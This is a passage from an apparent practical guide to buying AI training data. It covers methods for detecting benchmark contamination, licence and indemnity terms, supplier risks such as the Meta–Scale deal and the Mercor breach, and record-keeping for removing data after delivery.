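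Stock phrases cause false alarms even with long n-grams. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) gives the example "a i only b ii only c iii only d ii and iii", which is a common set of answer choices. Microsoft kept a list of such phrases for its program to ignore. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a set of medical models, uses a different safeguard. A sample that shares one 8-gram with a benchmark question becomes a candidate for removal, but the program removes it only if about half or more of the text still matches when the sample and the question are lined up.

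### Two large searches with decon

The Allen Institute for AI built a program called decon to search the training data of its Olmo 3 models for benchmark questions. It first takes short runs of tokens from each training document and looks them up in an index of benchmark text. It then works outwards from each match to find how much of the question the document contains. Rare phrases count for more than common ones, and short questions have to match more closely than long ones.

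The search is fast. In a demonstration on its page, allenai's program *decon* searched 5.16 million web documents in 214 seconds and flagged 1,851 of them. One flagged document was a page of physics problems run together without punctuation, with a benchmark question about a silvered lens in the middle.

Ettinger and colleagues found whole test or validation sets inside public datasets in Olmo 3's data. Some had a template wrapped around the questions, so the words between questions differed from the benchmark.

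Even careful developers can miss exact copies, as the Olmo 3 team did with the ZebraLogic puzzles. A buyer can test its search by planting benchmark questions in a copy of the delivery and checking that the search finds them. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) describes a similar test at the data supplier Surge AI. Mehta and Chen planted 28 passages of training text in benchmark questions, and their search for 13-grams found all 28.

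The K2 Team, which developed the K2-Horizon family of open models from Abu Dhabi, adapted decon for a larger search (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). It used 8-grams instead of the default 5-grams and divided each benchmark item into a question, an answer and sometimes a passage, so that a document containing only the question scored lower than one containing all the parts. The team removed whole documents that scored 0.85 or more.

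The search removed 88,625 documents from 30 datasets. Those documents contained 197,149 matches (one document can match several questions). MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, accounted for 84.6% of the matches. Two other sources, which the team was still cleaning, had another 8,462 contaminated documents.

About 172,000 of the matches scored 0.95 or higher, so most were nearly exact copies. The team acknowledges that its search can't find paraphrases or translations, so this doesn't show that edited copies are rare. The team searched for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 whose scores it reports. A buyer that may use other benchmarks later should at least log where those benchmarks' questions appear.

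### Nemotron 3.5: a shortlist and a model as judge

NVIDIA used a more thorough method on the post-training data for its Nemotron 3.5 models. It checked the data against 30 benchmarks in four stages, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026):

1. The program reduces each training sample to its problem statement and strips out wording that recurs throughout the dataset.
2. It compares the sample with every benchmark question using two signals, described below. For each question, it shortlists the 20 samples with the highest combined scores, plus the top two on each signal.
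3. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the shortlisted pairs that pass a minimum score on either signal. It labels each pair as a direct copy, a paraphrase, answer leakage, method leakage, a harmless overlap in style, or unrelated. It also rates the unfair advantage from 0 to 4.
4. The program removes a sample if any of its pairs has one of the four contaminating labels and a rating of at least 3.

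One signal is verbatim overlap, the share of the question's 8-grams and 13-grams that appear in the sample. The other is semantic overlap, which compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and a similarity of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. The program cuts the question and the sample into overlapping pieces of 512 bytes and uses the highest similarity between a piece of one and a piece of the other, so it can find a question inside a long document. The judge reads a question and sample if their semantic overlap is at least 0.75 or their verbatim overlap is at least 0.5.

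NVIDIA removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data. These samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of those NVIDIA checked. The judge found severe contamination in only about 3% of the pairs it reviewed, so removing everything on the shortlist would have discarded a lot of good data.

Some of the removed samples would be very hard to find by matching words. Several problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions, appeared in Chinese. Some of these asked for the sum of the answer's numerator and denominator instead of the fraction. Other samples were longer problems that included answering a benchmark question as an intermediate step.

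To measure how much the method misses, NVIDIA altered questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) and GPQA Diamond (multiple-choice science questions) in 13 ways and mixed them with questions from other benchmarks in the same fields. The judge identified 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions and 79.1% of the GPQA ones, and wrongly flagged one of 12,763 unrelated questions. At thresholds that produced no false alarms, verbatim overlap alone identified 26.3% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions and semantic overlap alone identified 61.2%.

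The next table gives the share found by at least one of the three methods, for some of the alterations.

| Change to the question | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Buried among other questions | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translated | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Cut to its beginning | 90.2% | 68.8% |
| Restated in more general terms | 73.6% | 65.0% |
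| Words deleted | 67.1% | 55.3% |

These rates are somewhat too low because some altered questions had changed so much that they no longer revealed the original. But real data could be harder to search, since the judge checks only the shortlisted samples. If a supplier generated 50 variations of one benchmark question, a shortlist of at most 24 samples would leave out more than half of them. The buyer can remove the matches and repeat the search until it finds no more. For a small delivery, the buyer can instead shortlist the benchmark questions closest to each training item.

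### Why 0.09% of the data can match 6% of the questions

NVIDIA's percentages imply about 23 million training samples and 30,000 benchmark questions, so a complete copy of all 30 benchmarks would have made up only 0.13% of the training set.

A supplier's claim that its data is "99.9% free of benchmark questions" is almost worthless, because in a delivery of a million items the remaining 0.1% could contain two complete tests of 500 questions each. The buyer needs to know what share of each test appears in the data, since an average hides the differences between tests. NVIDIA found matches for an average of 6.0% of questions across 30 benchmarks, but for a quarter of the questions in MATH-500 and none in eight of the other benchmarks.

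Results for each source are just as important. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists how many samples were removed from each of 16 fine-tuning datasets for a Swiss model. Most of the datasets lost less than 0.1% of their samples, but one multilingual dataset lost 60,367, or 17.41%. A rate that high could mean that the supplier built the dataset from benchmarks or that the matching rule is too loose, so someone should read a selection of the matches.

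### Comparing cost, coverage and errors

The best comparison of these methods is *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026), which examined 16 public datasets of mathematics problems. Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs of training items and benchmark questions without knowing which methods had flagged them. The accuracy figures below come from three datasets that Xin held out for the final test, and the removal figures cover all 16.

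| Method | Flagged pairs that were real leaks | Known leaks found | Items removed, out of 1.67 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or nearly exact match | 100% | 7% | 82 |
| Word overlap added | 70% | 30% | 1,021 |
| Embedding similarity of 0.95 or more added | 82% | 63% | 1,491 |
| Embedding similarity of 0.90 or more added | 67% | 88% | 2,720 |
| Embedding similarity of 0.80 or more added | 16% | 99% | 16,067 |
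| Model judge | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

The judge was clearly the best method. However, "known leaks" includes only leaks that the initial search shortlisted, so all the methods probably missed more than the table shows. Accuracy also varied. In the other 13 datasets, only 18% of the pairs flagged by word overlap were real leaks.

Loose embedding thresholds remove good data because many mathematics problems resemble one another. In a separate check, Xin found that 52 of 59 items removed at a threshold of 0.80 were different problems from the ones they matched. If a buyer applied a similar threshold to 2,000 tasks costing $1,000 each and removed the 100 it flagged, about 88 good tasks, worth $88,000, might be lost. An expert could read all 100 flagged pairs in a day or two.

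Xin's and NVIDIA's error rates aren't directly comparable, because the two sources define contamination differently. Xin's reviewers counted it as a mistake to remove a training problem that used the same template as a benchmark question but had different numbers. NVIDIA's judge could label such a problem as method leakage and remove it. A buyer should decide how to treat these problems before comparing search tools.

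Speed and cost limit how much data each method can practically search. At the speed in the demonstration, decon could search a billion documents in about ten hours. Embeddings need a model to process all the text, which *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) considers prohibitively expensive for very large datasets. The judge costs the most per pair. If each sample NVIDIA removed came from one severely contaminated pair, the judge processed roughly 700,000 pairs. At an assumed one cent per pair, that would cost $7,000, while judging every possible pair would cost about $7bn.

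It therefore makes sense to search pretraining text with n-grams and to add embeddings and a judge for the smaller post-training datasets, where leaks do more harm. Using embeddings to shortlist possible matches and a judge to check them dates back at least to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), which found that n-grams missed rephrased questions and embeddings alone flagged too many questions that weren't leaks.

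### Code, images, multi-step tasks and other languages

Renaming the variables in a program changes most of its n-grams but not what it does. The tool Dolos avoids this problem by converting each program into a syntax tree, a diagram of its structure, and comparing parts of the trees. For tasks based on real software projects, the buyer can compare project names. Mehta and Chen removed every training task from projects that appeared in three coding benchmarks. This may discard useful tasks, but it doesn't depend on matching text.

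Images need a separate search, for example with the perceptual hashes used to find illegal pictures. On ChartMuseum, a chart-reading benchmark, Mehta and Chen's text search flagged one question because its generic wording matched a training question about a different chart. It missed two other questions whose charts overlapped with charts in the training data.

In a multi-step task, the answer may be in a file, a database or the reference solution instead of the instructions. NVIDIA's method would miss it there because it compares only problem statements. Mehta and Chen also searched the grading criteria and, for tasks set in simulated companies, the databases and files. Searching these produced false alarms in one workplace benchmark, where 27 of the 65 tasks shared a 13-gram with the training data, but the matches were stock strings such as field names and timestamps.

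Their results also show that overlap thresholds can miss near-duplicates when a supplier writes both tests and training tasks. None of the 75 tasks in ComplexConstraints, Surge's own benchmark, crossed the main thresholds, but a closer review identified three as near-duplicates of training prompts. A buyer should have someone review the closest matches to a supplier's own tests, even if they score below the threshold.

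To find benchmark questions in other languages, the buyer can translate the data into the benchmark's language before searching, or use embeddings that work across languages and have a judge check the matches. With either method, the buyer should test the search by planting translated questions in each language the data contains, since a search that works for Spanish may fail for Tamil.

### Searching without full disclosure

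Suppliers may refuse to hand over a whole dataset before payment, and buyers don't want suppliers to see their private tests. For public benchmarks, the supplier can run the buyer's search program on its own machines and send the report. The buyer then repeats the search on delivery to check the report.

Private tests are harder to protect. Even if both sides compare only ordinary hashes of their n-grams, one side may be able to recover the other's text by guessing words. Suppose the supplier receives hashes of the tank question's 8-grams and already has a text containing the first eight words. It can find the ninth word by trying 50,000 common words until a hash matches, then find the tenth the same way. It would recover the whole question in at most 500,000 guesses, which takes an ordinary computer about a second. A buyer could use the same method to reconstruct much of a supplier's dataset.

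A neutral third party can prevent this. The buyer and supplier agree on a secret key, use it to compute their hashes, and send the hashes to the third party, which can count matches but can't test guesses because it doesn't have the key. Neither side sees the other's hashes. The third party should report the matching items only to the buyer, because a supplier that learns which of its items matched will also learn roughly what questions are on the test.

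Hashes find only matching words. To find paraphrases, the third party has to read both sets of text on an isolated machine, run the embeddings and the judge, and delete everything afterwards. Researchers already run a somewhat similar public service, Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, which checks submitted benchmarks against large open datasets. According to *Infini-gram mini* (2025), the service labels a question "dirty" if at least 80% of its 50-character strings appear in the data, and "suspicious" if at least 20% but less than 80% do. A buyer shouldn't upload private tests to a public service, but could pay an auditor to run a similar search confidentially.

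The simplest option is a contract that lets the buyer reject contaminated items after delivery and sets the refund. The buyer can then run every search on its own machines, using all its private tests, without showing the supplier any questions. The supplier may suspect the buyer of inventing matches to save money, so the contract should let an independent reviewer compare the rejected items with the test questions.

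## Contract terms that divide the remaining risk

Some pirated books, faulty tasks and benchmark questions will get past even a careful buyer's checks. The contract determines who pays for the resulting losses and what the buyer may do with the rest of the data.

### Permitted uses

A buyer may want to use the same data in several ways, and a licence for "AI purposes" leaves both sides unsure which uses the price covers.

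| Use | Buyer's case for including it | Supplier's case for limiting it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | This is usually the reason for the purchase | The model may compete with the supplier's own product |
| Evaluation | Staff want to test models on part of the data | Weak, as long as the data stays inside the company |
| Retrieval, in which a model looks up documents while answering | Answers are more accurate and current | Readers may stop visiting the source, so the supplier wants a fee per use |
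| Display of passages to users | Users can check what the model tells them | Long passages can replace the original |

In 2021 the legal-research company Fastcase licensed its database to a start-up, Alexi, for "internal research purposes", and barred commercial or competing uses. Fastcase alleges that Alexi later used the data to train and run a public AI research service, according to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025). An engineer might well regard training as internal research, so the contract should mention training explicitly. Even the term "machine learning" can be ambiguous, and Proskauer advises separating models that generate content from those that only detect patterns or classify data.

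Older licences rarely mention generative AI. Practical Law's *Generative AI Contracting in the Media Industry* (2024) gives the example of an advertising agency that licensed an image library for one commercial. If the licence limits the agency to that project, it probably doesn't cover training a model.

A buyer that signs a narrow licence can also give up rights it would otherwise have had. For example, a licence from the data company LNRS forbids customers to train a generative model on its content. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) argues that a developer can breach such a contract even if copyright law would have allowed the training, and that a court can order the developer to stop. US courts sometimes hold that federal copyright law displaces contract claims, as Judge Alsup did with X's website terms. But a negotiated licence is harder to escape than website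 terms.

### Which models, and for how long

Terms.Law's *AI and Data Licensing* recommends that most companies that license out their data allow its use in a single model and charge extra for later ones. That lets the supplier earn more as the data proves useful. But developers often make a new model by training an old one further, or by training a small model on a large one's answers, and a one-model licence would leave the buyer and supplier arguing about which of these needs another fee. A simpler licence covers every model whose training starts during its term and states what happens to models derived from them.

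The contract should also cover text made from the corpus. If the buyer uses a model to rewrite 10,000 repair manuals as questions and answers, the supplier may claim rights to the rewritten text, since licensors often want to own or control derived works.

The length of the licence matters less than what happens to trained models when it ends. Suppliers like short terms because prices may rise, and a buyer can accept a short period for receiving the data and training on it if it can keep the models. Otherwise, as Terms.Law warns, the buyer will have a model trained on data that it may no longer have rights to. Ezel's *AI Training Data License Agreement*, a template, requires the buyer to stop new uses and return or delete its copies when the licence ends. A separate schedule, which the buyer should never leave blank, specifies whether it may keep an existing model and its weights.

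Early termination raises the same problem. Microsoft has published a template agreement for sharing training data that lasts a year and lets either side leave for any reason with 90 days' notice. In a commercial deal, a supplier could use such a clause to demand more money after the buyer has finished an expensive training run, unless the contract lets the buyer keep its trained models after termination.

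The supplier can fairly object that a model may earn money for years after the last payment. To address this, the supplier could charge more at the start, or an annual fee for as long as the model is on sale. The contract should not require the developer to withdraw a model whose weights it plans to publish, because nobody can recall the copies.

### What one book licence contains

HarperCollins licensed some of its older non-fiction books to an AI company. The publisher did not name the company, but *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists it as Microsoft. The company pays $5,000 per title, which HarperCollins splits equally with each author who opts in. According to the Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal*, the publisher doesn't count the author's half towards any advance the author still has to earn back.

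The HarperCollins licence lasts three years, and the AI company agreed not to scrape pirate sites and to act against infringement. The Bookseller's *HarperCollins and AI* reports that users can't get more than "200 consecutive words and/or 5% of the book's text". The choice between "and" and "or" matters because 5% of an 80,000-word book is 4,000 words, or 20 separate passages of 200 words. A contract should also specify whether the limit applies to each answer, each user or all users combined.

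Publishers Weekly's *Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal* (2024) reports that some agents were unhappy with the deal. One objected to recommending a deal with an unnamed buyer and questioned what a three-year limit meant if nobody can untrain a model. He also wondered whether $2,500 was enough, given how much was unknown.

The opt-in protects the buyer as well as the authors. The Authors Guild explains that trade publishing contracts typically reserve for the author any right the contract doesn't mention, so a publisher that sells training rights without asking may be selling something it doesn't own. Cambridge University Press asked 20,000 authors for permission, according to The Bookseller's *HarperCollins signs contract with tech company to use limited number of titles*. Taylor & Francis, Wiley and Oxford University Press also made AI deals, and drew complaints that their authors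 could not opt out. Academic contracts often transfer more rights than trade contracts do, so those publishers may have been entitled to sell training rights. A buyer should still ask to see the contracts.

### Warranties and audits

A warranty is a statement of fact in the contract, and the buyer has a claim if it is false. Suppliers often add "to the best of our knowledge", and a buyer that finds pirated books in the data must then also prove that the supplier knew about them.

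A supplier with thousands of contributors can't verify every item, so it has some reason to want a qualified warranty. A fair division is for the supplier to give an unqualified warranty for material it made, commissioned or collected itself, and a qualified one for the rest, along with a promise to carry out specific checks. The supplier should also warrant that each contributor signed a consent agreement covering commercial training, and attach the wording.

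A contract for synthetic data needs a warranty covering the data used to train the generator. Terms.Law suggests a promise that the supplier obtained that data under a licence, consent "or other lawful authority". The supplier could argue that fair use gave it lawful authority to scrape, so a buyer that is paying to avoid copyright disputes should ask for named licences instead.

No supplier can honestly promise that its data contains no benchmark material, because it can't see private tests and people disagree about what counts as a leak. A workable warranty has these parts:

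- The supplier lists the benchmarks it has searched for, with their versions, the search method and the threshold.
- It promises that no item exceeds the threshold.
- It promises that its writers did not consult, translate or adapt questions from those benchmarks.
- It discloses any benchmarks that it or its writers have helped to create.

The buyer can test the second promise by repeating the search. To test the third, it needs audit rights, which let it inspect records and question people. These rights must cover subcontractors, since ROSS's trouble came from memos that a contractor and its subcontractor had written. National Law Review's *Pre-Contract Due Diligence and Operational Safeguards for AI Vendor Engagements* (2026) warns that a customer may be unable to inspect subcontractors directly. It suggests making the vendor responsible for everything they do and giving the customer a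 right to approve them. Both suggestions concern AI products but suit data purchases equally well.

Suppliers resist audits because their lists of experts are valuable and their files contain other customers' work. An independent auditor can inspect the files and report only whether they support the warranties. The two sides can limit audits to one a year, plus another whenever the buyer finds evidence of a breach.

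### Acceptance periods and remedies

The buyer needs time to test a delivery before accepting it, while the supplier worries that the buyer will train on the data and then reject it without paying. Thirty days per batch would usually be enough for the tests described earlier. In return, the buyer can agree not to train on a batch until it accepts it.

A numerical acceptance rule is better than a standard such as "professional quality". Suppose the buyer checks 100 random tasks from a large batch and may reject the batch if three or more are faulty. The buyer would reject a batch with 5% faulty tasks 88% of the time, and one with 1% faulty tasks only 8% of the time. Both sides can calculate those odds before signing and change the rule if they don't like them.

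Some faults appear only later, such as a benchmark question that a better search finds six months after delivery. The contract should therefore give the buyer longer to claim for contamination and ownership problems, perhaps a year for contamination and at least three for copyright. US copyright owners have three years to sue, and that period may not start until they discover the copying.

A refund alone may not cover the buyer's loss. Suppose a buyer trains on 2,000 tasks and then finds that 40 of them are benchmark questions. At $1,000 per task, the refund is $40,000, but on Mechanize's assumptions the buyer also spent $2,400 per task on computing, or $96,000 for the 40. The two sides could instead agree on a payment of $3,400 per contaminated task, which would cover both amounts. US courts generally enforce a fixed sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a punishment.

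The supplier could object that it doesn't control the buyer's computing budget and that the buyer should have searched the tasks before training. The contract could therefore require the supplier to pay the larger sum only for tasks that would have passed the agreed search, and the ordinary refund for those the buyer could have caught. The supplier could also provide replacement tasks, but the buyer would need to search those too, because a hurried supplier may reword the rejected ones.

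### Indemnities

A warranty gives the buyer a claim against the supplier, while an indemnity covers claims by third parties, such as a novelist who sues the buyer over a pirated book. Practice varies a good deal. A lawyer in Paul Weiss' *Indemnification Issues in the AI Space* says there is "no real market" for who bears the risk when a model repeats its training material.

**Who defends the claim.** Suppliers like to choose the lawyers and control the settlement because they are paying. But the buyer has more to lose once a claim exceeds the supplier's liability cap, and a supplier might accept a settlement that restricts the buyer's model. The buyer should at least be able to veto such terms, and to take over the defence if the claim exceeds the cap.

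**Exclusions.** Indemnities commonly exclude claims that arise because the buyer changed the product or combined it with something else. Training always mixes a corpus with other data, so an exclusion that makes sense for a machine part could remove nearly all of a data buyer's protection. The buyer should limit the exclusion to claims that would not have arisen from the supplier's data alone. The supplier can reasonably exclude uses outside the licence and problems the buyer knew about.

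The risk from a model's outputs is harder to divide. Terms.Law advises buyers to seek a promise that no output will be a derivative work of any one licensed work. A supplier will probably refuse because it doesn't control the buyer's model. The buyer is more likely to get a promise that the supplier won't sue over outputs within an agreed limit, such as HarperCollins's 200 words.

Suppliers usually cap their total liability, often at the fee. Suppose a buyer pays $2m for a licence, the indemnity is capped at $2m, and there is a 5% chance of a successful $30m claim, roughly what 10,000 pirated books would cost at the *Bartz* settlement rate. The buyer would have to pay $28m of that claim itself, so its expected cost is 5% × $28m = $1.4m.

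| Indemnity | Supplier's available money | Buyer pays if the claim succeeds | Buyer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped at $2m | Enough | $28m | $1.4m |
| Capped at $10m | Enough | $20m | $1m |
| No cap | Enough | $0 | $0 |
| No cap | $3m | $27m | $1.35m |

If the data is worth $3m to the buyer, it loses $400,000 on average by buying the $2m licence. Raising the cap to $10m would save the buyer an expected $400,000, so it should pay no more than about that for the change. Better checks may protect the buyer for less. If tracing the data's origin cuts the chance of a claim from 5% to 1%, the expected cost under the original cap falls to $280,000.

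The buyer should check whether legal fees count towards the cap. If they do, $1.5m in fees would leave only $500,000 of a $2m cap for a settlement. Many contracts also exclude indirect losses, and a supplier may argue that these include the cost of retraining a model. If the buyer wants that cost covered, it should be listed in the contract as a recoverable loss.

**The supplier's ability to pay.** Buyers tend to overlook the last row of the table. An unlimited promise from a supplier with $3m is worth barely more than a promise capped at $2m. Sama, a data-labelling company that had worked for Meta and OpenAI, told creditors that it was liquidating (Perrigo, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026). It had announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended a major contract (TechCabal, *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*).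 Sama had also advertised a contractual guarantee of 98% first-batch acceptance, according to a company profile by YesPress. A customer with a claim under that guarantee would now probably have to wait with the other creditors.

Low margins also explain why solvent suppliers insist on liability caps. Mercor's gross margin was 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子. At that margin, a $2m contract leaves $660,000 before overheads, and one $30m claim would use up the gross profit from about 45 such contracts.

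A buyer can ask for a guarantee from the supplier's parent company, proof of insurance that covers copyright claims over training data, or the right to hold back part of the fee. A buyer that holds back 20% of a $2m fee for 18 months has $400,000 available during that period even if the supplier goes out of business.

### When a supplier also works for rivals

Weinberg and Hornstein report that Mercor has told potential investors its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A developer's orders reveal what its models do badly and what it plans to improve, so each of these companies has reason to worry about what Mercor learns.

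An exclusivity clause stops the supplier from selling the same tasks to a rival, but the same experts can write similar ones for that rival the next week. The contract also has to keep the specification, the model's mistakes and the order volumes confidential. The buyer can ask for separate project teams and a gap of some months before anyone on its project does similar work for a competitor.

Suppliers reply that experts can't forget what they have learned, and that customers pay for general experience. Foody presents Mercor's work for both AI developers and other businesses as an advantage: "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." A clause that lets the supplier reuse general know-how is reasonable, provided it excludes the buyer's tasks, graders and test results.

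Full exclusivity is often unnecessary. *The Economics of AI Training Data* lists the HarperCollins licence as non-exclusive, along with a $10m music licence from SourceAudio and a $200m, three-year licence of anonymised patient data from Tempus. Exclusive tasks cost much more, so a buyer might pay for six months' exclusivity only in the one subject where it hopes to lead.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

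In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3bn for 49% of Scale AI, then one of the largest data suppliers, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The deal left Scale's other customers with a supplier almost half-owned by a competitor.

Google planned to leave Scale, and Microsoft and xAI were also backing away, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025). The companies feared that Scale's work would reveal their research plans to Meta. Google had spent about $150m with Scale in 2024, or 17% of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend about $200m in 2025.

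OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence. It confirmed within days that it was phasing out Scale, but said it had started before Meta's investment because it needed more specialised data (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). Google had also been diversifying its suppliers for over a year, although the deal seems to have turned that gradual shift into a plan to leave Scale altogether.

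Scale said it was still independent and still worked with all its customers, but by November 2025 its website no longer listed OpenAI, Google or xAI, according to CNBC's *Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025). Its revenue still rose from $870m in 2024 to just under $1bn in 2025, as Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) reports. This doesn't show that the AI developers stayed, because Scale's new chief executive shifted investment from data labelling towards building AI applications for large companies and governments.

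Reuters' sources said Google could leave quickly because of how data-labelling contracts work. A buyer with a longer commitment needs a change-of-control clause, which lets it leave if a competitor buys more than, say, 10% of the supplier. A threshold of 50% would not have covered Meta's purchase. The clause should also require the supplier to give notice and return or delete the buyer's confidential files. Suppliers can reasonably ask for payment for finished work and a few weeks' notice, because they have recruited people for the project.

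### The Mercor breach

In late March 2026, hackers published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, free software that connects programs to AI models. They were online for about 40 minutes and were designed to steal passwords and access keys from any computer that ran them. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

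The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the data reportedly included source code, recorded interviews and identity documents, and the breach may have exposed the Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. One of those affected filed a class action on 1 April.

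Mercor's customers also worried that the hackers had taken details of their training methods, such as how they select data and instruct the people who label it. Nobody has publicly confirmed how much of this the hackers took. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. Meta had still not resumed by July, according to 茄子, and Weinberg and Hornstein do not name it among Mercor's top customers.

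The breach did Mercor little visible financial harm. Its revenue kept growing, and its $20bn valuation in November was double that of October 2025 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). Buyers therefore can't assume that fear of losing business will make a supplier careful.

Contracts can require the supplier to store each customer's files separately, report a breach within a day or two, and let the buyer suspend work without penalty. Buyers often also ask for a higher liability cap for security failures. But it would be very hard to prove what a leaked training method was worth, so buyers are better protected if they give the supplier only a general description of the model's weaknesses, without its name, scores or training plans.

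### Collective licences, marketplaces and machine-readable terms

Direct deals suit large archives and commissioned work, because the two sides can negotiate every term above. They are a poor way to license data from small owners. If each contract costs $10,000 in staff and legal time, signing 5,000 small publishers would cost $50m on top of their fees.

With a collective licence, one organisation licenses many owners' works and divides the money among them. STIM, which represents Swedish songwriters, launched one for AI training in September 2025, and Germany's GEMA has proposed a licence that would cost 30% of a music generator's net revenue. A revenue share can work for a company that sells only generated music, but it would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model because most of the model's income has nothing to do with songs. The buyer also has to check which uses the licence covers.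 The Copyright Clearance Center's annual licence has covered some AI use since 2024, but only inside the customer's own business.

Marketplaces let owners list content and buyers choose from it. In January 2026 the internet company Cloudflare bought one of them, Human Native, and in February Microsoft launched a marketplace that pays publishers when AI services use their articles in answers. Those payments cover retrieval and may not cover training. The marketplace's own terms also matter, because an operator that only introduces buyers and sellers may give no warranty about the seller's rights.

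Machine-readable terms let a crawler find the price automatically. Really Simple Licensing, whose first full version came out in December 2025, lets a website publish a file with separate terms for training and for AI answers. The publisher can require nothing, credit, or a payment per crawl or per use.

| Route | Who sets the terms | Main risk for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct deal | Buyer and supplier | High negotiating costs |
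| Collective licence | The collecting organisation | Gaps in the works or uses covered |
| Marketplace | The operator and the seller | Weak promises about ownership |
| Machine-readable terms | The website | The website may not own the text |

Buyers have a growing number of ways to license training data. Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025), a list updated in October 2026, includes individual deals, collective licences and other schemes. The Alliance keeps the list partly to show that licensing markets exist, which helps copyright owners in court, so a listed scheme may have few customers. For frontier training, direct deals are still the safest choice for any source large enough to justify one.

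## Keeping records and removing data after delivery

A buyer may learn years after a delivery that some of the data was pirated or contained benchmark questions. It then has to find every copy of the affected files and every model trained on them, although engineers rename, filter and merge files soon after they arrive.

### What to record

The data-governance team keeps a dataset register, a database with an entry for each source in each delivery.

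| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Hash of each file on arrival, with the date | To prove what the supplier sent |
| A permanent ID for each item | To follow the item after reformatting, which changes its hash |
| Supplier, source, licence and expiry date | To find the terms that apply to an item |
| Test results, with the version of each search program and benchmark list | To establish what the buyer could have found at the time |
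| Approvals, with names, dates and conditions | To establish who allowed which use |
| Datasets made from the source, including generated text | To find derivatives |
| Training runs that used the source or its derivatives, and when each run did so | To find affected models |
| Location of every copy, including backups and contractors' copies | To delete the files |

Busy engineers forget to fill in forms, so software should record the training runs automatically. The simplest way is to have the training program reject any file without an ID in the register.

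The register should also cover public datasets, because most new open datasets for post-training reuse older ones, according to *OpenDataArena* (2025). *Tracing the Roots* (2026) searches public training data for 4,406 questions from the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH. The DeepScaleR dataset contains 3,502 of them. Skywork-OR1, which draws on both DeepScaleR and Omni-MATH, contains 4,265, and SYNTHETIC-2, which draws on Skywork-OR1, contains 1,014. A buyer that recorded only the name SYNTHETIC-2 would have no reason to suspect that the dataset contains Omni-MATH questions.

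### Finding the models that saw a source

Suppose a buyer discovers that its supplier had no right to sell 10,000 forum threads. The register has these entries:

| Dataset | Made from | Used to train |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture 7 | The forum threads and 30,000 articles | Model A |
| Question set 2 | The forum threads, rewritten by a language model | Model B |
| Answer set 5 | Model A's answers to new questions | Model C |
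| Mixture 6 | The 30,000 articles only | Model D |

The team starts with the threads and traces each dataset to whatever engineers made from it. Engineers trained Model A on the threads, Model B on a rewritten version, and Model C on answers from a model that had processed the threads. Model D is unaffected. A search for the original files would have found only Model A.

The team may also need to know how much of the source a model was trained on. If Model A's run stopped after 40% of a shuffled mixture, it was trained on only about 4,000 of the threads. The team can list those threads if it recorded the order of the data.

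### When a fault comes to light

The team first blocks the source in the register so that no new training run can load it, and pauses any run that is using it. Nobody deletes files until counsel has decided what to keep as evidence.

Next, the team traces the copies and derivatives and decides which of them have the same problem. For example, a paraphrase of a leaked benchmark question is still a leak, but a list of facts from a pirated textbook may not infringe copyright, because copyright doesn't protect facts. The team should also keep a list of the deleted files' IDs, so that restoring an old backup doesn't bring the files back.

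| Fault | What has to stop | Whom to tell | Possible claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| False ownership warranty | All use of the source | The supplier and any insurer | Refund and indemnity |
| Valid erasure request | Use of that person's data | The person, and companies that received the data | Costs, if the supplier broke a privacy promise |
| Expired licence | Any use that the contract doesn't allow to continue | The supplier, if it is owed proof of deletion | Usually none |
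| Missed benchmark leak | Use of the items, and reliance on the affected scores | Anyone who relied on the scores | Refund or the agreed sum per item |

Under European data protection law, a company normally has one month to answer an erasure request. If it erases the data, it must also tell the companies it passed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

Licence expiry dates need automatic reminders because nobody complains when a licence ends. According to Gibson Dunn's *Europe Data Protection January 2026* (2026), the French regulator CNIL found that a music streaming service's contractor had kept data on more than 46 million users after its contract ended and used the data to improve its own services. This came to light because someone published the data on the darknet.

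The buyer should notify the supplier quickly, since many contracts set a deadline for claims. The training records support a claim for the cost of wasted computing. If the buyer keeps training after it learns of the fault, it may be unable to recover the later costs and may look like a wilful infringer.

### Why a model keeps what it learned from deleted files

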